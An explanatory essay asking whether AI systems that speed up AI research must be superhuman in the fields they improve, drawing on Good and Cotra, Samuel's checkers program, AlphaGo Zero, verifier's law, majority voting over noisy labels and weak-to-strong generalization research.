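# Must an AI that speeds up AI research be superhuman in the domains it advances?

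## What does it mean for an AI to be superhuman at what it improves?

AI research, also called AI R&D, is all the work of making better AI systems, from choosing a direction to writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Until a few years ago people did almost all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, and some of the companies that make them want to hand over more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also gave March 2028 as the company's date for an automated AI researcher, which in the full sense of the term is a system that can do all the work of a human AI researcher, including choosing what to try.

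Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. A system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than the best human experts, not merely faster or more cheaply. Suppose an AI system does research that produces a superhuman predictor of protein structures. Must the first system already be superhuman at biology or at AI research, or can it be superhuman at neither?

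### The stages of AI research

Economists who study automation break jobs into tasks, and in the United States they usually take the tasks from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to help much with AI research. One task, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attempts a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since sorted its own researchers' use of AI agents (systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) into the same categories, which it calls Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

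Suppose a company wants its language model to make fewer mistakes about contract law. The work would go roughly like this:

- Decide: the company settles what to work on and who gets the computing power. Does contract law deserve a month on its best chips, or should that month go to a training recipe that did well on a small model and might do well on a large one?
- Design: a researcher turns the wish into a plan. She proposes to train the model on old disputes with known outcomes, and to train a second model in the same way except for the disputes, so that any difference between the two has one likely cause.
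- Build: engineers write the code and assemble the data. Often they also make reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. At a workshop in 2025 an employee of a leading company described making about a thousand of these with AI tools, far more than he could have made alone, as Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* (2026).
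- Run: someone launches the training, watches the measurements as they come in, and brings the run back to a healthy state when it goes wrong.
- Analyze: the new model scores higher on the legal test. The researchers have to work out whether it learned some law or whether the test questions had slipped into its training data.
- Communicate: the team writes a memo for the people who will decide what comes next.

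Ability at one of these tasks is a poor guide to ability at another. In a follow-up report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 35% of attempts at launching them, though both tasks belong to Run. The figure was 25% for code that serves finished models to users. AI systems have done least in the Decide stage. In its September report, OpenAI said that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote and that people still set the priorities. Similarly, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, reports that no AI system disclosed by any company sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. People's contribution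 to Decide is largely research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying before anyone knows the results.

The list describes how people do the work, and an AI system might not need every item on it. Epoch AI gives the memo as an example, since AI systems may have other ways to share their findings. Epoch AI also says that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not include.

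### Skill at research and skill in the target domain

Here, the builder is whoever does the research, whether a person, a team or an AI system, and the target domain is the field in which the new system should excel. In the example above, the target domain is contract law. Skill at AI research includes picking a training method, writing code that works and recognizing when test questions may have leaked into the training data. Skill in contract law includes reading a clause and predicting how a court would interpret it. Legal skill can help the research, because a builder who knows some law will write better training examples and catch wrong answers sooner. But a builder can also get that help by hiring lawyers or using cases whose outcomes are on record.

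Speed, price and number of copies are also separate from skill, and much of what companies publish about AI in research concerns these three. One machine learning researcher at the 2025 workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. He could have done those tasks himself, so the gain was in speed. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents, at the prices it charges customers, and that its research staff as a whole got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. None of these figures measures whether an agent does any task better than the best human researcher.

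The number of copies of an AI system is especially easy to mistake for skill. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that soon after AI systems can replace human AI researchers, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. That could greatly speed up research without making any single copy better than a good human at anything. How far copies make up for skill depends on the task. A million average programmers can get through a lot of code, but a large group of average chess players can't match a grandmaster by working together.

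If we set aside speed, price and numbers, a builder can have both skills, just one, or neither. "High" in the table means roughly the level of a good human professional, which is well short of superhuman.

| Skill at AI research | Skill in the target domain | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Professional programmers at AI companies who build coding assistants |
| High | Low | The makers of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program stronger than any of them and than any professional |
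| Low | High | A chess engine, which beats every human player and cannot do AI research |
| Low | Low | GPT-4, when it did small coding jobs for researchers at work on stronger models |

The most important case for the puzzle is that of AlphaGo Zero's makers, who were good at research but far worse at Go than the system they built. Could an AI system be in the same position? Programmers who use coding assistants have an easier time. As Toner and colleagues point out, AI research is the application of AI that developers know best, so they can quickly tell when a coding assistant has done something foolish.

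Systems with no skill at AI research have contributed to it. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an earlier study from Epoch AI, mentions narrow AI systems that helped to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (most of the arithmetic in running a neural network), cut the cost of cooling data centres and design chips. Each contributed one skill to a process that people ran. GPT-4, by contrast, had neither skill at a professional level but still did a little of everything, and the researchers who used it supplied what it lacked.

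AI research can also be the target domain. A builder trying to make a better AI researcher uses the same skill it is trying to improve, so "superhuman in the domain it advances" means superhuman at AI research. Recursive self-improvement always involves this case, whatever else the systems learn.

### Good's argument and Cotra's objection

The best-known argument about machines that improve machines, from Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, starts with an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever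 make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The argument has an unstated step. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it should be able to design a better machine than they did, meaning one better than itself.

Good's argument depends on only one of the machine's talents, its ability to design machines. Its superiority at law, poetry or chess matters only for the conclusion that people would have nothing left to invent. The argument gives a reason to think that superhuman skill at everything would be enough to set off an explosion, but no reason to think it is necessary. Good himself had earlier started with a less capable machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), the machine that starts the process has only the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton".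 People educate it, teach it how it is made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. In the same essay, Good considered the possibility that machines would only ever do work that takes "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory. He thought even those machines would almost certainly transform scientific research.

Good also gave a small, early example of a program outdoing its makers. Programs could already prove elementary theorems, and he noted that some of their proofs were better than the programmers would have thought of. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by matching the triangle with its own mirror image. The programmers could have proved this anyway, but the program's proof was neater.

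In "AIs accelerating AI research", an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence from the time when GPT-4 was a leading model, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before any single system is better than people at everything. She finds the picture that most people take from Good's 1965 argument too all-or-nothing. In that picture, people do all the research and progress is steady until they build a machine better than people at everything. The machine then does all the research and progress shoots up. GPT-4 could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs, and researchers Cotra knew were already handing it simple tasks. If those tasks go faster, the next model arrives a little sooner and can take on harder tasks, so the model after that arrives sooner still. The end state may still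 look much like the one Good described.

Cotra's evidence at the time was anecdotal. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one researcher put off coding and did other work until it came back. This shows that the researcher had come to rely on the tool, but it is weak evidence of how many hours the tool saved. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases. Later figures are firmer, though they come from a company measuring its own product. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Some of that work can be useful even if the agents are not superhuman at AI research or anything else. Cotra's objection to the idea that acceleration has to wait for an ultraintelligent machine seems to me clearly right.

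### Four things "must" could mean

Whether a system must be superhuman depends on what its skill has to achieve. The lowest bar is to speed up AI research at all. Toner and colleagues use "automation" broadly, for any use of AI that accelerates the work, and systems well below the level of a human researcher qualify. They still need enough skill to save more time than people spend checking and repairing their output.

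Whether a large speed-up requires superhuman AI is harder to settle. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a hypothetical scenario from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. The AI systems would be superhuman in output, but people would still make the choices that call for the most taste. The work left to people could then hold up everything else, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. So the size of the speed-up depends mainly on how much of the work AI systems can take over and how quickly people can do the rest.

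Full automation means that the research goes on without people. Cotra offers a test for it in a later post on Planned Obsolescence: if the leading company fired its whole technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and she places it among three milestones:

- Adequacy: AI systems can make some progress with no people at all, however slowly.
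- Parity: removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would make progress faster.

AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a human with an engine can draw against another engine only by deferring to the machine on every move. Cotra sets the bar for full automation a little above parity, and at parity people would probably still be better than AI systems at many important subtasks. Full automation in her sense therefore does not require superhuman skill at every stage. It does require breadth, because if AI systems could not do one stage at all, the work would stop once the people had gone. She thought the agents of the day would probably get stuck within weeks if left alone, though she did not think this was entirely obvious.

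The most demanding reading concerns self-sustaining acceleration, in which each gain comes faster than the last with no added computing power or people. Fully automating the research does not guarantee this. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI systems take over a growing share of the research but capabilities still level off, because each round of work yields too little to drive the next. According to Forethought, acceleration sustains itself only if the feedback from better AI researchers outpaces the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

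A process that won this race would make AI systems increasingly skilled at AI research, but participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed about what other abilities the systems would gain. Some found it self-evident that a system highly capable at AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall far short in other fields unless someone did the costly work of gathering data and adapting the system to each one.

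## How have people built systems that outplay them?

The oldest examples of builders who were good at AI research but much weaker in the target domain come from board games. The rules of these games fit on a page, but nobody can write down how to play them well, so a builder who wants a strong program has to get the skill from somewhere other than their own knowledge of the game. Arthur Samuel tried this with checkers in the 1950s. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, did it with Go between 2015 and 2017 in a series of programs called AlphaGo.

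### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running by 1952 and one that could learn by 1955. He opened *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) by claiming that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It worked through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and the moves after those, at least three moves deep and as far as 20 when a run of captures left the position unsettled. It gave each position at the end of these lines a score. Then it assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program, and picked the move that came out best on that assumption. The score was a weighted sum:

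score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Piece advantage is the program's lead in pieces, with kings counting for more than ordinary men. Each x is a measurement of the board, such as how many moves a side has open to it, and each w is its weight. Samuel listed 38 measurements that might be related to winning. He did not know how much each one mattered, or even whether a high value was good or bad, so he had the program pick 16 at a time and set their weights.

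The program needed evidence of good play to correct its weights, but its only measure was the score it was trying to correct. Samuel got around this by using the look-ahead, since a crude score is usually a better guide when it is calculated several moves ahead. If the program rates a position at +4 and its look-ahead one move later gives +10, the first rating was probably too low. The program then puts more weight on the measurements that had counted in its favour and less on those that had counted against it. After many such corrections, its score for a position without look-ahead comes closer to what a long search would find.

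The program practiced by playing against itself, as two players Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero. This change was meant to be drastic, in case Alpha was stuck with a way of scoring that small changes could not improve.

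Alpha began its first test of 28 games very badly. Some fairly good amateurs who played it around games 15 to 21 agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". Samuel reports that by the end it was considered "a better-than-average player". That is much weaker than the claim at the start of his paper. The program still had not learned to win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that a greatly improved version could not outplay checker masters. So the program was not superhuman, and if it did outplay Samuel, that was a lower bar, since he was not a master himself.

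Still, his program played decent checkers even though he couldn't explain how to. He tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, so he left them out. He had found some of the measurements on his list more or less by accident, and they had nothing to do with the usual checkers lore. He was also tempted to give the program standard openings, but didn't.

Samuel did have to decide for himself that having more pieces is good. He noted that if the sign of the piece-advantage term were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers. He regarded the piece advantage as part of the definition of the task and never let the program change it.

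### AlphaGo and its human teachers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A handmade scoring formula was enough for Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody had made that approach work well in Go. Strong players talk about "threat" and "life-and-death", but as The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explained, it is much harder to express these ideas literally enough for a computer.

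DeepMind therefore had a program learn the skill from records of human play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company trained a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, to predict the human's move in each position from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. The network predicted 57% of the moves correctly. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, with training that made winning moves more likely. After this practice, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, and AlphaGo used both kinds of network to guide its look-ahead.

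In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Fan held the second-lowest of the nine professional grades, and he won two of the five informal games they also played. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

The builders of these versions could not play at champion level, but they relied heavily on strong human players. In 2017 DeepMind built a system without that help.

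### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training cycle that goes like this:

1. Network: a single neural network takes in the board and the last few positions. It outputs a probability for every possible move, p, and a number between −1 and 1, v, that estimates who will win. At the start both are meaningless, because the network's adjustable numbers are random.
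2. Tree search: before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play into the future. It favours moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner there, and the program averages that estimate into its record of every move along the line. The number of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, and the program uses these to choose its move.
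3. Game result: the program plays both sides to the end, and the rules decide the winner. Every position in the game then gets a label, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training target: training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. In symbols, it makes the quantity (z − v)² − π·log p as small as it can, along with a small penalty that keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely. The first part is large when the network misjudged the winner. The second is large when it gave little probability to moves that the search preferred.
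5. New network: after every 1,000 training steps the updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best. The best network plays the next 25,000 practice games, and the cycle starts again.

The search lets the network improve on itself. Suppose that early in a game the network gives some move a 10% probability, and the search finds the move promising and spends half of its simulations there. The training target for that move is now 50%. Next time the network will suggest the move immediately, so the search can use its 1,600 simulations to look for something better still. At every stage the network learns to copy a stronger player, which is the same network combined with search. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched, on a scale where a player 200 points ahead wins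 about three games in four. The game results matter too, because without them the network would only learn to match its own evaluations.

Samuel's checkers program also adjusted its quick judgements towards the results of a search, and Beta also changed only when Alpha had beaten it. Silver and colleagues trace temporal-difference learning, a standard method of correcting earlier estimates with later ones, to his program.

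### Three days of self-play

DeepMind ran the cycle for three days without human intervention, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing these games one at a time at 0.4 seconds a move would have taken about twelve years, so DeepMind ran many at once.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of Lee's match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none. During training it rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a pattern of captures that runs diagonally across the board and is one of the first things human players learn.

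To compare AlphaGo Zero with a network that learned from people, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design only to predict the moves in human games. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The second network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54% right against AlphaGo Zero's 49%. AlphaGo Zero's lower accuracy is what one would expect if it had surpassed the professionals, since a player who always chose their moves could not beat them by much.

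But the second network never practised against itself, so its defeat is little evidence of how a program would do if it started with human games and then moved to self-play. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, is a closer comparison because it started from human games and then learned by the same self-play method. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. However, Master also used hand-made descriptions of the board, and Silver and colleagues do not separate their effect from that of the human games. There is very strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero could do without human examples, but much weaker evidence that they would have held it back.

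The Economist wrote that AlphaGo Zero was as far ahead of Ke Jie, then the best human player, as Ke was ahead of a keen amateur. It concluded that no human could ever beat the program in practice, but people have since beaten other superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions the programs evaluate incorrectly.

### What the builders had and lacked

From Samuel to AlphaGo Zero, the builders put in less and less knowledge of the game, and the programs got stronger.

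| Program | What the builders put in about the game | Use of human games | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | The rules, the value of pieces, 38 measurements that might matter | For testing | Better than average |
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | The rules, hand-made descriptions of the board, some local patterns | 160,000 games to imitate | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | The rules, a scoring method, the shape and symmetry of the board | None in training | Beat the version that beat Lee 100–0 |

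AlphaGo Zero's developers had other strengths, the most important being their knowledge of learning algorithms. They adopted a network design from image recognition, which added more than 600 Elo points over the older AlphaGo design. Merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Someone who understood neural networks but had never played Go could have proposed both changes.

They also had exact rules, so the program could work out the consequences of any move without error, and as many practice games as their computers could play. Making the score exact took some care. Under the usual human rules, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries of territory are settled, so they trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply to any final position.

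Some of AlphaGo's builders knew Go well. Aja Huang, a leading author of the 2016 paper, was a strong amateur player. Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to the first version, is an author of the 2017 paper, which credits him with helping to build the tests of playing strength and to manage and advise on the project. Someone who understands Go can tell whether a program's mistakes come from inexperience or from a bug, and can see why it was odd that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, a basic capturing sequence, only late in training. But Fan Hui could not have taught AlphaGo Zero to play as well as it eventually did, since even the version that beat him was rated about 2,000 Elo points below the final program. None of the builders played at world-champion level, and by the end even a champion's advice on which of two moves was better would have helped little.

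The method did not depend on Go either. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that DeepMind applied to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with no knowledge of each game beyond its rules. The paper contrasts AlphaZero with the best chess programs, which experts had tuned so closely to chess that adapting them to another problem would take a lot of work.

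### Whose ideas made AlphaGo Zero better

AlphaGo Zero shows that a builder need not excel in the target domain. It is much less clear what these cases imply about a builder who is mediocre at AI research, because none of these builders were mediocre at it. DeepMind's team was among the best in the world. When the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in 2017, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, told the news agency AFP that AlphaGo was not programming itself (Le Roux, 2017, *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*). "The clever insights making Zero better was due to humans," he said, adding that he would start to worry when software began to suggest such approaches.

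Sandberg's remark separates getting better at Go from improving the way a system learns, a distinction the phrase "taught itself" blurs. AlphaGo Zero became vastly better at Go over three days, but it kept the learning method people had written. People decided to try self-play from scratch, designed the network and built the training system. An automatic procedure tuned some of the search settings, which is a small piece of research work, but people chose to use it and decided what it should tune. David Silver, who led the project, told AFP that algorithms had mattered much more than data or computing power. If he was right, the builders' research skill was their most important contribution.

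AlphaGo Zero could not have helped to build its successor either. It could do nothing except play Go, which is why Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, called it "an idiot savant" in Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input*. To do the work of DeepMind's team, an AI system would need the team's skill, and getting better at Go would not bring it any closer to that.

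The other limit is that these systems need a perfect way to score results. Samuel chose checkers partly because its goal and rules are definite, and he remarked that the rules of many economically important problems are not. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one side's gain is the other's loss. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, hoped to extend it to any problem that comes down to an intelligent search through an enormous number of possibilities, such as protein folding. DeepMind later tackled protein folding with AlphaFold, which learned from known structures. A contract dispute also ends with a winner, but a court can take months to name one, so a system could not learn from disputes as quickly as AlphaGo Zero learned from the 4.9 million games it played against itself in three days.

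## How can a weak teacher or a simple test produce a skill the builder lacks?

Few fields have results that can be scored as exactly as Go's, so a builder who is weak in the target domain usually needs another way to tell which answers are good. The builder may be able to use a test to recognise a good answer that nobody involved could have produced. Mediocre teachers may be right more often as a group than any of them is alone. Sometimes even a single teacher who knows less than the student is enough.

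### Picking winners with a checker

If a language model solves a certain kind of programming problem in only one of every 100 attempts, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A checker, meaning any person, program or measurement that shows whether an attempt succeeded, can identify a success without being able to solve the problem. For example, someone who can't write a sorting program can still check whether a list is in order.

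To turn one good answer into a skill, the builder trains the model on the answers that passed, so that it gives answers like them more often, and then moves on to harder problems. The model needs fewer attempts as it improves. If it succeeds 10% of the time, it needs only 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, but if it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs about three million. If it never succeeds, there are no correct answers to train it on.

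The AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from this in an essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He argues that training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions at once, each within seconds. It also helps, he says, if the check closely tracks real quality and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best, works on problems of this kind. It needs to solve a given problem only once, so it can find a valuable answer without becoming good at similar problems.

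Wei also points out that advance work can make checking easier. An answer key makes solutions to a competition maths problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for code. But somebody has to write the answer key, and that person usually needs the skill in question. To go beyond what any expert can do, a builder needs checks that don't depend on knowing the answer, as with the hexagons. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. For example, it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people.

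The evidence for verifier's law is weaker than the name suggests. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. The law is also difficult to refute because it covers only solvable tasks, and one could always call a stubborn task unsolvable. As a rule of thumb about where training works well, it fits the Go programs and much of what has happened since.

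Suppose the checker passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. In 300 attempts, the model that succeeds 1% of the time produces about 3 right answers and 297 wrong ones. The checker passes the right answers and about 15 of the wrong ones, so about 17% of the accepted answers are right. The table gives the share for other models and checkers.

| Share of attempts that are right | Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Checker passes 1% | Checker passes 0.1% |
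| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17% right among those accepted | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

More attempts don't help, because 3,000 attempts give ten times as many right answers as 300 but also ten times as many wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers may not help either. If a faulty program passes a fixed set of software tests once, it will pass them every time. Nearly all the answers from a model that has learned to imitate the passing ones will also pass, but if it reproduces right and wrong answers in the same proportion, still only 17% will be right.

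Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often solutions that pass a few tests are actually wrong. They used two sets of simple programming problems. Each problem came with a few tests, and other researchers had since added many more. Stroebl and colleagues had models of different strengths write dozens or hundreds of solutions to each problem, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran these against the larger set. The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, even with unlimited tries. A builder therefore can't always make up for a weak model by generating more solutions. But the effect came largely from the problems with poor tests, so better tests would shrink it.

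Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when accepting a wrong answer does some harm. It was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Proof checkers are an exception. These programs verify every step of a formal mathematical proof and never accept an invalid one, so a model can make any number of attempts. Someone still has to check that the theorem it proved is the intended one.

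When a checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the same problem is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If each attempt's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the top scorer's lead over the average attempt is error. If errors are occasionally enormous, the top scorer among enough attempts will lead almost entirely because of error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a builder can't tell in advance how hard they can optimize a score before the results get worse, and that strong enough optimization will plausibly reach that point by default. The argument is theoretical, and it matters most where nobody can check the score against anything else.

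### Averaging many imperfect teachers

One way to catch a checker's mistakes is to add a second checker. If the second also passes 5% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only 0.25% of wrong answers will get past both. The share of accepted answers that are right then rises from 17% to 80%.

The same effect can turn a group of mediocre teachers into a good teacher. Suppose eleven trainee lawyers each judge whether a contract clause is enforceable, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, six or more of them will rarely be wrong about the same clause, so a majority vote is right 92% of the time. Voting only helps if each trainee does better than chance. If each were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 25% of the time.

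A neural network can do this averaging without an explicit vote. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits and deliberately made some of the training labels wrong. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when all the labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Each image had only one label, so there were no other labels for that image to correct a bad one. But many images of a 7 look alike, and even with 80% of the labels wrong, "7" was still the most common label among them, appearing 20% of the time compared with about 9% for each of the nine wrong digits.

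The network learned about as much from 60,000 labels that were wrong 80% of the time as from 1,000 correct ones. A builder can therefore make up for poor teachers by collecting more labels, as long as the teachers' errors are random, a condition that Guan and colleagues state.

Guan and colleagues' main experiment used real doctors, whose errors are probably less random. Eye specialists and senior trainees graded more than 120,000 photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors grading the same image agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. Three retina specialists set the test grades, discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion got 23.83% of the test images wrong. Another network learned to predict each doctor's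 grade separately and took a weighted average of the predictions, which reduced the error to 20.58%. The experiment compared the networks with each other and not with the doctors, so it doesn't show that a network beat the people who taught it.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Suppose the trainee lawyers, who were each right 70% of the time, all learned from the same outdated textbook, which gives the wrong answer for a fifth of clauses. On the other clauses each trainee is right 87.5% of the time, and the majority is almost always right. But the majority gets every clause in that fifth wrong, so it can't do better than 80%, however many trainees with the same textbook are added. Professionals in the same field usually share much of their training, and so do AI models that learned from similar data.

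In chess, a model did outplay all of its teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and another up to 1,500. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that reproduces the players' moves in their original proportions can't beat the best player it learned from. Suppose that in some position 45% of players find the best move, 30% make one mistake and 25% make another. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 45% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. So they had the models play the most likely move almost every time.

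With this change, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than its teachers, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in the data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players lose through occasional blunders that differ from player to player. A rating of 1,500 is still modest, slightly below the weakest setting of the chess engine used as a test opponent. Averaging removed the mistakes that differed between players but could not add ideas that none of them had, so the experiment gives no reason to think that beginners' games would be enough to train a superhuman player.

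### One weak teacher and a strong student

A builder's only teacher may be worse than the student could be. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studies how people could train future models that know more than they do. Nobody had such models to experiment with, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers, which gave a "strong ceiling", the best performance they could expect from it.

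The outcome measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75%, and the strong ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, one that did as well as if it had learned from correct answers would score 1, and one that did worse than its teacher would score below 0.

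All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
| --- | --- | --- |
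| Language questions | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | A reward for confidence, to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when student and teacher were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels |

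The students nearly always beat their teachers, even though their training rewarded them for agreeing with the teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already picked up the relevant concept during pretraining, its initial training on text. For example, suppose a model that has read thousands of court judgments now learns from contract clauses labelled by a trainee lawyer. The labels only have to show the model that the task is to judge whether a clause is enforceable, not teach it contract law, and many of the trainee's mistakes will fit that task less well than the right answers do.

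Some measurements support this account. Larger students repeated their teacher's mistakes less often, even though larger models have more capacity to memorise them. The confidence reward in the table trains the student to commit to its own answer even when that answer disagrees with the label. It helped most when the student was much larger than the teacher, and could make results slightly worse when the two were similar in size.

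The student can also learn its teacher's errors. With unlimited examples and enough training, it would copy the teacher perfectly and PGR would fall to 0. In reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, accuracy often rose and then fell within the student's first pass through the examples. Stopping at the best moment would have helped, but Burns and colleagues could only find that moment by looking at the correct answers, which a builder with only a weak teacher would not have.

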